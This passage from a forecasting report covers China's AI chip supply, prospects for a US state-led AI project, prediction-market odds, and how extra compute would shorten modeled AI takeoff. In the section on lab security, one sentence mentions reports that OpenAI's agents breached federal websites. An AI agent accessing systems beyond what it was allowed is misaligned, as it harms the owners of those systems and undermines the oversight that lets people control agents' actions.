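| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.6–1.8 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, came to almost the same total. This makes the total more credible, though two estimates this uncertain could agree by chance.

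Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the known allegations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and allows for undetected cases. Its median estimate is 660,000 through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest extensive smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

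Renting is usually legal, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Chinese companies seem able to use distant data centers for large training runs, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly already train their best models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are feasible because of connection delays, but most of the communication in a training run takes place inside the data center.

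China's share of world compute depends on what you count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about 14%, including rented chips.

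TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) gives a more recent official figure of 2,185 EFLOPS for China's AI computing capacity in June 2026, where one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. If the figure is for 16-bit operations, as seems likely, it equals 2.2 million H100s, or about 7% of the world total at the time, compared with 12% in the AI 2027 scenario.

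China's official target for 2030 is computing capacity equal to about 10 million H100s. Reaching it requires capacity to grow 1.4-fold a year, far below the global rate of 2.6-fold. Chinese planners often set targets they expect to beat, but this one doesn't suggest that they plan to catch up with the United States.

### Plenty of power, too few chips to use it

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and added over 500 GW of generating capacity in 2025, though much of that was solar and wind, which generate power only part of the time. This large supply of electricity makes inefficient chips less of a problem. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's 384-chip system needs 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's competing system to do the same amount of computing. Horinger uses about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent,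 nearly twice as much as OpenAI.

At that rate, 10 million H100-equivalents would need 21 GW. Quickly finding that much power for AI would be very difficult in the United States, but it is a small fraction of what China adds in a year. China can also build data centers faster than it can fill them with chips. China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 GW of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Filling 7 GW at Horinger's efficiency would take 3.3 million H100-equivalents, which is almost four years of Huawei's current output.

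Cheap power would become a much bigger advantage if China could buy or make good chips in large numbers. Until then, it mostly lowers the cost of running the chips China already has.

### Has China nationalized AI?

The nationalization that AI 2027 predicted for mid-2026 has not happened, but the Chinese state has become more involved in AI in several ways.

The Chinese state has bought into DeepSeek. State investors supplied 27% of the company's 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) second round, compared with 2% of its first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. China Mobile, China Telecom and several state financial companies each put in 2–8 billion yuan, while the national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan in each round. Technology companies supplied more than twice as much as the state over the two rounds.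 Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that the first round left the founder, Liang Wenfeng, firmly in control. State investors with a minority of the shares can't easily force DeepSeek to merge with Alibaba, although the Chinese government may be able to do so using its other powers.

China has also restricted some AI researchers' travel. In March 2025, news reports said that DeepSeek had collected some employees' passports and that officials had advised AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States. These measures keep knowledge in the country, but they don't make researchers at competing companies work together.

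State direction is clearest in chip purchases. Officials have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's weaker chips and have told state-funded data centers to use domestic ones. Under the 2 trillion yuan plan, Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). These policies guarantee sales for Huawei and its suppliers, which helps them expand, but leave Chinese labs with less compute in the meantime. A government trying to win a race in the next two years would probably let its labs buy as many Nvidia chips as they could.

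In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but companies could still offer them through websites or apps, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft also exempts technology that companies have already made public. The controls would give the state more say over where Chinese AI goes, but companies would still develop it separately.

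The closest thing China has to pooling is a plan to connect its data centers into a single network by 2028. Officials already monitor computing capacity nationwide. But the network is meant largely for ordinary businesses, which could rent small amounts of computing through what the ministry calls "computing supermarkets". In June, China's AI chips were spread over many sites, including 52 with more than 10,000 chips each. Horinger has less than 4% of the official national total, compared with 40% for the development zone in AI 2027.

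### What full mobilization could add

If China's leaders decided in January 2027 to commit fully to one AI project, they would have perhaps 3 million H100-equivalents in China to draw on. Taking half of them would give the project 1.5 million, about as many as SpaceXAI has in Colossus 2. If the largest Chinese developer now controls a fifth of the country's chips, its compute would rise 2.5-fold. Much of the added compute would be hard to use in a single training run, because the chips include several generations from Nvidia, Huawei and a dozen smaller companies.

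Over two years, new domestic production might come to 3.5 million H100-equivalents:

- Huawei could make about 1.4 million with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, assuming that output rises steadily to Epoch AI's estimate for 2028.
- Other Chinese chip designers could make about 0.6 million with their share of that memory.
- Huawei's chips with slower memory would add 0.75 million at the 2026 rate, or 1.5 million if the state made SMIC divert capacity from phones.

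Most of this would happen without a mobilization. A mobilization would increase output by around 0.75 million H100-equivalents, half the capacity of Colossus 2. China could lose more than that if the United States responded by cutting off the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. By the end of 2028, China would have about 6.5 million on its own territory, or 2% of the world's total if global growth continues at its current pace.

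American policy could make a bigger difference than Chinese spending over those two years. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so a shipment of that size would double China's present stock. Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, but in April 2026 the orders were still waiting for approval.

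A mobilization could achieve much more in five years, because the government could pay for new memory factories. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year. If output climbed steadily to that level and stayed there, China would have about 35–50 million by the end of 2031, close to the world's current total. That would be enough for the training run that Berg and Ho thought the United States could carry out in 2027.

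China could do better if it built its own EUV machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them until after 2030. Tighter controls could slow SMIC and CXMT's expansion however much the state spent, because both companies still rely on foreign equipment and servicing.

### A race or a program of industrial adoption?

Analysts disagree about what China's leaders are trying to achieve. In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic argues that they are highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and have already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. It thinks Chinese labs stay within months of American ones only because they use smuggled and rented chips and copy the outputs of American models. It therefore wants stricter controls, which it says could give the United States a 12-to-24-month lead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but Chinese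 executives have also said a chip shortage holds them back.

Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and mainly want to use AI to strengthen the economy, with priority given to getting existing AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Officials' plans fit this description well. The computing network is one of six infrastructure programs intended to raise domestic demand, and the planning agency expects to spend more on underground pipes (5 trillion yuan) than on computing. The chief engineer of a government research institute says policy attention has moved from building computing facilities to making sure businesses use them.

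The labs may have different goals from the government. Liang has repeatedly told investors that DeepSeek is pursuing AGI, and state companies are now helping to pay for it.

The evidence up to December 2026 favors Chan's view of the government. A state racing toward AGI would concentrate its chips in one or two labs and import as many foreign ones as possible, and China is doing neither. But a government that can't get enough chips for a race has good reason to emphasize adoption, so its priorities could change if the shortage eased. They could also change after a shock, such as an American model breaking into important Chinese computer systems. A national project could then use the data centers, power supply and state telecom companies that China is building up for industry.

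## How likely a wartime-scale project is

The US government will probably gain more control over AI companies in the next few years, but a wartime-scale national project looks unlikely before the end of 2030. Berg and Ho suggest three marks of an AI "Manhattan Project": the government starts it, it pools private companies' computing power, and its spending on compute roughly matches the peak spending of the Manhattan Project or Apollo as a share of GDP. By December 2026 the United States had done none of these things.

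### The case for a project

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project depends on four premises:

- AI becomes decisive for military power.
- Officials recognize this in time.
- Private labs can't provide enough security or capital.
- Governments take over industries quickly in an emergency.

If each of the four premises had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 24%. The real figure would be higher, because a frightening demonstration of AI's military value would also make officials more likely to notice and act.

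Events in 2026 have strengthened the military premise most. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI that can threaten a country's codes clearly matters to its armed forces. Calling it decisive is a stronger claim, and the best evidence so far concerns hacking and code-breaking.

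Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and Trump said in September 2026 that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar (Gibson 2026, *Trump proposes 'AI Force' as debate over artificial intelligence regulation grows*). Federal spending is far smaller than this language suggests. In July, federal agencies committed over $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is about 4% of what the government would spend in one year if it devoted Apollo's peak share of GDP to AI today. The same day, the president's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

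Trump also doesn't think the country is in danger of losing, so he has little reason to start a crash program. He told TIME (2026), "We're winning against the world by a lot."

Officials could also act too late. If the first convincing warning is an AI that can already do AI research, several companies may have similar models within months, and a project would start after the period when it could have had the most effect. Officials would have more time if AI automated many ordinary jobs before it could do research, but such a long warning looks doubtful now that companies use the same models for both kinds of work. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* treats automated AI research as urgent, but in late 2026 its proposal was still for Congress to set up a committee.

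The premise about capital has held up worst. Four companies expect to spend over $700 billion this year, and investors barely reacted even when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk." In one market described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Anthropic's predicted value at its stock market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within days.

The labs' security is a better argument for government involvement. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China, and he said he had not known about the diversion. But the government responded with hearings and threats of penalties, which cost much less than a national project.

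Governments can take over industries quickly. President Wilson's railroad takeover took effect two days after he announced it. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac less than six weeks after a new law allowed it. In both cases Congress had already granted the power and the industry was visibly failing. AI companies are growing fast, and Congress has passed no comparable law for them.

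### Why a project may never come

Private companies developed most electrical technology and still supply it, even though electricity spread quickly and no modern army could be equipped without it. Someone reasoning from the same premises could have wrongly predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. The military can leave most of a supply chain open if the important secrets are in the last few steps. A rival with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the right blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of their production the government oversees. If AI is more like electricity, the Pentagon can buy a general model, add its own secret data and tools, and leave the labs in private hands.

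This argument gets weaker as models need less help. A spy who steals a model that can hack into networks by itself has most of what an attacker needs. Training such a model also takes an enormous cluster, which could be a chokepoint like uranium enrichment. These would be good reasons to guard the model's weights and watch large clusters, but much weaker reasons for the government to buy the chips.

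Some analysts therefore expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control through many smaller measures and takes full ownership only as a last resort. It could take seats on labs' boards, require approval for large training runs, or station inspectors inside labs, as it does at nuclear power plants. Buying the companies would be much harder, because Google and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion and their AI labs are closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Many policymakers also believe that competition put the United States ahead.

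The events of 2026 fit this forecast well. The government restricted one of Anthropic's models, and officials discussed taking shares in AI companies. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. These measures increased the government's influence without adding compute. But the forecast is hard to prove wrong, because almost any government action could count as soft nationalization. It is also of little use for predicting what would happen in a major war.

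Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that the heads of AI companies, like a president who alone can order a nuclear strike, make decisions that could harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear weapon, AI may do most of its damage indirectly, when people misuse a model after a company has released it. A secret project could protect its own models without doing anything about the ones already in use. It could also leave one person in charge, the president instead of a chief executive. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with AI's dangers, and a race would leave it less. Her objections are better evidence that a project would be unwise than that it won't happen, because Congress could still be persuaded by a bad analogy.

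The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the free-market case. It opposes government shareholdings as well as full ownership, because officials would end up choosing which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. The institute prefers broad taxes and general regulation. If it is right, bad choices would cancel some of the speed a project gained from extra chips. The atomic bomb project is a counterexample, but its managers had one well-defined goal and no customers to satisfy.

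### Calls to nationalize

Some people want a government takeover of AI companies for reasons unrelated to a race with China. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI a "weapon of mass destruction" in the hands of a few oligarchs and wants the government to seize the companies without compensation. His main concern is democratic sovereignty, but he also cites safety, including an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He wants to use the Defense Production Act, but the act no longer allows the government to requisition property.

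Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a 5% government stake in each leading company, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs in September, but when TIME asked about taking shares, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

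These proposals would change who owns AI and who profits from it, but none is a plan to buy more compute. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes one version in which OpenAI would donate its shares to a public fund, so the company would receive no new capital. Confiscation would probably reduce AI spending by scaring off investors.

### What could set one off

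| Trigger | Public spending on AI | Government control |
|---|---|---|
| War with China over Taiwan | Large increase, but few new chips to buy | Large increase |
| Catastrophic AI incident | Small increase, mostly for security and testing | Large increase |
| Clear Chinese lead | Possibly a large increase | Moderate increase |
| Collapse of private finance | Possibly large, but mostly replacing private money | Depends on the terms of the rescue |

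A war with China is the most likely route to spending 1% of GDP on AI, because Congress would worry less about the deficit. The war with Iran shows that a smaller conflict can instead take money away from AI.

After an accident, governments usually restrict the technology involved. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, regulators stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and tightened their rules. A disaster caused by an American company's model would probably bring similar restrictions. A devastating Chinese cyberattack might instead persuade Congress to spend more, since voters would blame China.

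The closest precedent for a Chinese lead is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. It led to the creation of NASA within a year, but NASA's spending did not peak until 1966. Buying more chips might also do little to address the cause of a Chinese lead in AI. China has far less compute than the United States, so it would probably have got ahead through better algorithms or stolen models. Congress might still spend heavily, because it can provide money more easily than a new algorithm.

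A financial collapse could lead the government to both fund AI companies and take control of them. The Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the government still controls them. But voters might resist rescuing AI companies. Ackerman wrote his second article partly because readers had angrily mistaken his first for a call to bail the companies out. Politicians could respond by demanding government ownership in return for any rescue.

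### When the state slows AI

The strongest AI bills now before Congress would restrict development. Hashim and colleagues describe three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require a license before a company releases an advanced model, which would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.
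- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let regulators limit how fast models' capabilities, or the inputs to developing them, could grow.

A release license would delay a lab's revenue, but the lab could keep using the model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act would have a greater effect on takeoff because it also covers models that companies use only internally. Suppose regulators let training compute only double each year, instead of growing fivefold as it has recently. After two and a half years, the largest runs would use about a tenth as much compute as on the current trend, which would cancel out a tenfold increase in spending.

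None of these bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but it would allow emergency orders almost immediately. Trump opposes regulation and could veto any of them.

Public opinion could slow AI without a new federal law. In a poll that TIME cited to Trump, 71% of Americans opposed building data centers, and a national project would need sites for many gigawatts of them. The newsletter Transformer also found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown. A candidate who promised to build the world's largest AI cluster with public money would take a considerable political risk.

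### What forecasters expect

The most careful estimate comes from a workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Participants considered who would build the first "AIR-10", roughly an AI that could speed up AI research tenfold. Assuming that someone in the United States built the first such system by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that it would come from a project led by the US government. Their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

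The 34% breaks down into a government-led consortium (14%), a single private contractor (9%), a government lab (4%), a nationalized company (4%) and a company compelled by law (3%). So even these participants mostly expected cooperation with industry. They were not asked whether the project would have a wartime budget.

Most questions on betting markets and forecasting sites are about government control of AI companies. Octagon AI tracks one on Kalshi, where people bet real money. Metaculus, which combines volunteers' forecasts, has a similar question, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). The table also includes three questions from Manifold, which uses play money: *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* and *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*. Some of the odds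 are old.

| What has to happen | Deadline | Odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | | | |
| US government takes "operational control of any private AI company or project" | Before 2030 | 40% (June 2026) | Kalshi, via Octagon AI |
| US government takes control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% (November 2025) | Metaculus |
| US government manages Anthropic directly, or can override its leaders on core business decisions or on developing or deploying models | End of 2027 | 14% (April 2026) | Manifold |
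| **Spending** | | | |
| US or China invests at least $10 billion in a single public AI project, or nationalizes a lab worth more than that | By 2030 | 77% (April 2026) | Manifold |
| US national security project moves at least 200 researchers to a secure site, with $1 trillion spent on its compute | Before 2029 | 35% (January 2025) | Manifold |

Kalshi's 40% is weaker evidence than it looks. People had traded only 419 contracts, each worth at most $1, so a few hundred dollars could move the price. A takeover of a small startup would also count. The Anthropic question is also loosely worded, since a law letting officials block new models might count as power to override the company's leaders on deployment.

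The spending questions cover very different amounts. An investment of $10 billion is 0.03% of US GDP, and a Chinese project of that size would also count. A trillion dollars over 2027 and 2028 would be about 1.5% of US GDP a year. The 35% probability for that outcome dates from January 2025 and is far too high now that nearly half the time has passed without a project.

None of these questions is directly about whether the government will spend 1% of GDP. The closest was Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, which would resolve "yes" only if Congress approved at least $50–100 billion by June 2025. Traders gave this an 8% chance in April 2025, and Congress did not approve the funding.

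As of late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median date for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028. Yet they gave only an 11% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. They may expect a project to start too late, or to pay private companies to do the work. Some of the launch forecasts are probably out of date, because the early end of their range, July 2026, had already passed.

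There is roughly a 5% chance that a crisis pushes government spending on AI compute to 1% of GDP, or about $322 billion, in at least one year by the end of 2030. This estimate multiplies three guesses: a 30% chance of a severe enough war, Chinese lead in AI or financial collapse by then; a one-in-three chance that the government responds mainly by paying for AI compute; and a 50% chance that this spending reaches 1% of GDP in time. More cautious guesses (20%, one in four and one in three) give about 2%, and bolder ones (50%, one in two and two in three) give 17%. Government control of at least one leading lab by the end of 2030 is more likely, at perhaps 20%, because it needs much less money and more kinds of crisis could bring it about.

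## How much a state spending jump changes modeled takeoff speed

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, merging rival labs would shorten a five-year takeoff by about six months, and a tenfold jump in spending would shorten it by about 15. These reductions are smaller if takeoff is already faster. Extra compute matters more in newer models, because labs also need it for the experiments that improve their software.

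### Eight years, five years or three

Davidson's best guess of a 4-OOM gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation rests on weak evidence. The summary of his model that Open Philanthropy published gives several reasons, which point in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs.
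- In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. By what Davidson calls a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would gain 120 points, enough to cross the gap. That suggests about 2 OOMs.
- If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from exercises lasting seconds but needs exercises lasting months for the rest, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.
- Companies often have to reorganize a job before AI can do any of it. By the time AI is good enough to justify the trouble, it may be close to doing the whole job, so the gap could be smaller.

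He then estimates how long the crossing takes in several ways. The last column divides the gap by the time.

| Calculation | Gap | Takeoff | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 4 OOMs | 8 years | 0.5 OOMs a year |
| Full model, human investment only | 4 OOMs | 12 years | 0.33 |
| Full model with AI helping, best-guess inputs | 4 OOMs | 5 years | 0.8 |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | about 3.3 OOMs | 3 years | about 1.1 |

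In the simple calculation, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year while the largest training run takes a rising share of the world's chips, and by 0.4 once that share stops rising. Davidson says the share triples each year, but the growth rate he gives for it, 72% continuously compounded, is closer to a doubling. His total of 0.7 OOMs also fits a doubling rather than a tripling.

AI's own contribution cuts modeled takeoff from 12 years to 5. If AI does half of all research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles their output. Running many copies of the AI could raise the gain to as much as eightfold. Takeoff is even faster in the median simulation, partly because it has a smaller gap and partly because research may be easier to automate than other work. The simulations give a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance that it lasts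 more than 12.5 years.

Davidson's model already includes something like a mobilization. When AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up", and world spending on chips starts to grow 22% a year, a rate he based partly on wartime munitions. The model may therefore already count the spending of a government that joins in at that point, so in the calculations below, a spending jump means compute beyond what the model assumes.

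### How much time a jump saves

A one-time jump lets the leading project skip part of the gap. If the pace is constant,

years saved = log10(compute multiplier) ÷ pace in OOMs a year

The 2.5-fold merger in AI 2027, for example, adds 0.4 OOMs. At 0.5 OOMs a year, that saves 0.8 years.

A government could instead make chip output grow faster. Doubling Davidson's growth rate from 22% to 44% (continuously compounded) adds just under 0.1 OOMs a year to the pace. The table compares this with three one-time jumps, including the 3.5-fold gain from merging the five leading American labs. The last column uses recent growth rates of 0.7 OOMs a year from training compute and 1.0 from software.

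| Years saved | 8-year takeoff (0.5 OOMs a year) | 5-year (0.8) | 3-year (1.1) | 2.4-year (1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold merger | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3.5-fold merger | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tenfold jump | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chip growth 22 points higher from the start | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, starting two years later | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Faster chip growth shortens the eight-year takeoff more than the 2.5-fold merger does, the five-year takeoff by the same amount, and the shorter ones by less. It takes 4.2 years to add as much compute as the merger (0.4 OOMs) and more than ten years to match a tenfold jump. The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because new chip factories take two years or more to build. If takeoff lasts less than three years, expanding chip production after takeoff starts saves at most a month.

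The number of AI chips has been growing by more than 44% a year without a mobilization. A government would have to raise that rate further, even though AI already uses much of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity.

### Why timing matters

Whether a jump shortens takeoff or only moves it depends on when the jump comes and on whether the compute is new.

In Davidson's simple calculation, the largest training run has to gain 4 OOMs during takeoff. It can gain 1 OOM by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, and everything else adds 0.4 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts (4 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years, which he rounds to eight. Suppose a government concentrates the chips 2.5 years before takeoff would have started, when the project is still 1 OOM short of the 20% mark. Takeoff then starts immediately, but the project can no longer gain from a bigger share of chips, so it has to cover all 4 OOMs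 at 0.4 a year. That takes ten years, so takeoff ends on the same date as it would have without the government's intervention.

Takeoff would probably end somewhat sooner in practice, because AI would start helping with research earlier. Still, a merger before takeoff could make takeoff last longer, because it does in advance what companies would otherwise have done during takeoff.

An early spending jump that buys compute nobody would otherwise have bought doesn't use up this room, so it moves the start and end of takeoff forward together.

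*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Investing earlier doesn't change the maximum speed of takeoff if investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway. But if investment still has room to grow when takeoff starts, more investment makes takeoff significantly faster.

During takeoff, an early jump saves more time than a late one, because the pace rises as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose the pace rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.4 OOMs a year, so that 4 OOMs take five years:

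| When the jump arrives | Saved by a 2.5-fold merger | Saved by a tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| At the 20% mark | 9 months | 21 months |
| Halfway across the gap, after about three years | 5 months | 13 months |
| Just in time to finish the crossing | 4 months | 10 months |

The size of the gap matters even more than the date. A tenfold jump covers an eighth of an 8-OOM gap, a quarter of a 4-OOM gap and all of a 1-OOM gap. The 2.5-fold merger covers 5%, 10% and 40% of the same gaps. Small gaps are also more likely when a project has the most room to take more chips. If advanced AI is easy to build, developers reach the 20% mark while their largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross most of the gap just by using more chips. This combination of a small gap and room to take more chips is one of the main reasons that some of Davidson's simulated takeoffs last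 less than a year.

Training runs could still be much larger. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, the world's 50 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3.5 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, nearly 700 times as many as the largest known training run used (2.8 OOMs more). But a state that put all its compute into one run would slow down other research.

### When software drives takeoff

Davidson's simple calculation treats software progress as separate from the compute budget. His full model includes the compute that labs use for experiments, and he warns that a shortage of it could slow software progress. The more software progress depends on experiments, the more a jump in compute would speed up takeoff.

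*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a case where AI progress depends entirely on compute. It measures progress by the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is roughly how long the tasks they can complete take people. Training compute raises the time horizon directly, and experiments raise it by producing better algorithms. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

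If that is right, a jump in compute eventually brings a jump in software too. Compute has recently grown by 0.7 OOMs a year and software by about 1.0, so each extra OOM of compute would eventually add 1.4 OOMs of software. A tenfold jump in compute would then put a project 17 months ahead, compared with seven months if software progressed at the same rate regardless. A merger that raised compute 2.5-fold would put it seven months ahead instead of three. The project would not get all of this gain immediately, because researchers would need time to run the experiments.

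The paper's model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to this possibility. If the objection is right, state compute matters more, because a government with spare chips can relieve the shortage that limits AI researchers. The extra chips help much less if AI can make progress with very few experiments.

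Most estimates fall between these extremes. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to some power below one. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives research compute an exponent of 0.45. Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model suggest a higher exponent. In the median case, cutting a company's research and training compute tenfold slows its progress about sixfold, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.78. The 80% interval runs from a 3.5-fold to an 8-fold slowdown, or exponents from 0.54 to 0.90.

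The table applies the exponents to a takeoff that would otherwise last a year:

| Estimate | Exponent | Length after a 2.5-fold merger | Length after a tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 0.45 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Simulations, low end | 0.54 | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Simulations, median | 0.78 | 6 months | 2 months |
| Simulations, high end | 0.90 | 5 months | 1.5 months |

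A merger would therefore save four to seven months. The simple formula gives a saving of only five weeks for a project that crosses 4 OOMs in a year. The estimates differ because extra compute gives the project a one-time jump forward in the simple formula, but speeds it up the whole way in this estimate.

These savings are probably too high. They assume that throughout takeoff the merged project has 2.5 times as much compute as the leader would have had. The simulations also tested cuts in compute, and increases may bring smaller returns. The two-month takeoff in the table would be shorter than a single 100-day training run. A tenfold jump is even harder to arrange in time, because merging the five leading labs increases compute only 3.5-fold.

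### GATE

GATE is Epoch AI's model of the world economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested. A "social planner" chooses the level of investment that maximizes the lifetime well-being of a typical household.

According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP. At the default settings, the model's planner puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI on the first day, which is in effect a global mobilization. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic and attributes it partly to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment such as robots.

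Raising state spending to 1% of GDP would change nothing in the basic version of GATE, because the planner already spends far more. The model is more useful for seeing why private investors might spend less than the planner. In one optional setting described in Epoch AI's documentation, investors avoid large early bets because they are unsure whether AI will pay off. In another, some of the benefits of research go to competitors. In both cases, a government could speed up AI by funding investments that are worthwhile for society but not for any single company.

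Actual spending has moved closer to the level the planner in GATE would choose since Epoch AI published the model. In March 2025, the planner's level, 10% of world GDP, was about 50 times actual investment in compute. AI investment is now close to $1 trillion a year, or around 1% of world GDP, so a tenfold increase would reach the planner's level. The figures for compute investment and AI investment may not cover exactly the same things, but private companies have probably already made a large part of the increase.

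GATE also includes costs for expanding too quickly, so a sudden jump in spending buys less. Epoch AI advises against treating the model's numbers as forecasts. GATE supports the view that an economy could rationally invest far more in AI than it does now, but it is poor evidence of how many months a particular program would save.

GATE and Davidson's model also cover the wider economy, where a state could have a different effect. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in AI capabilities from a takeoff in AI's impact on the world. In the published summary, he guesses that even unlimited numbers of fully capable AIs would raise GDP only about sixfold without additional machines and buildings. A government that built factories and power plants could therefore speed up AI's economic impact, even if they came too late to make AI itself more capable.

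### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company through three stages. AI first takes over coding, then matches the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without human help. In the second and third stages, progress depends heavily on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. With better taste, the company learns more from each experiment, but it still needs chips to run experiments.

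The AI Futures Project published this version in December 2025. In the median case under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, improvements in taste alone could not keep takeoff accelerating, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings would get faster.

Extra compute would save more time in the first case. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and a merger doubles the pace of research:

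| | Four doublings without the merger | With the merger | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% longer | 32 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| Each doubling takes 30% less time | 15 months | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |

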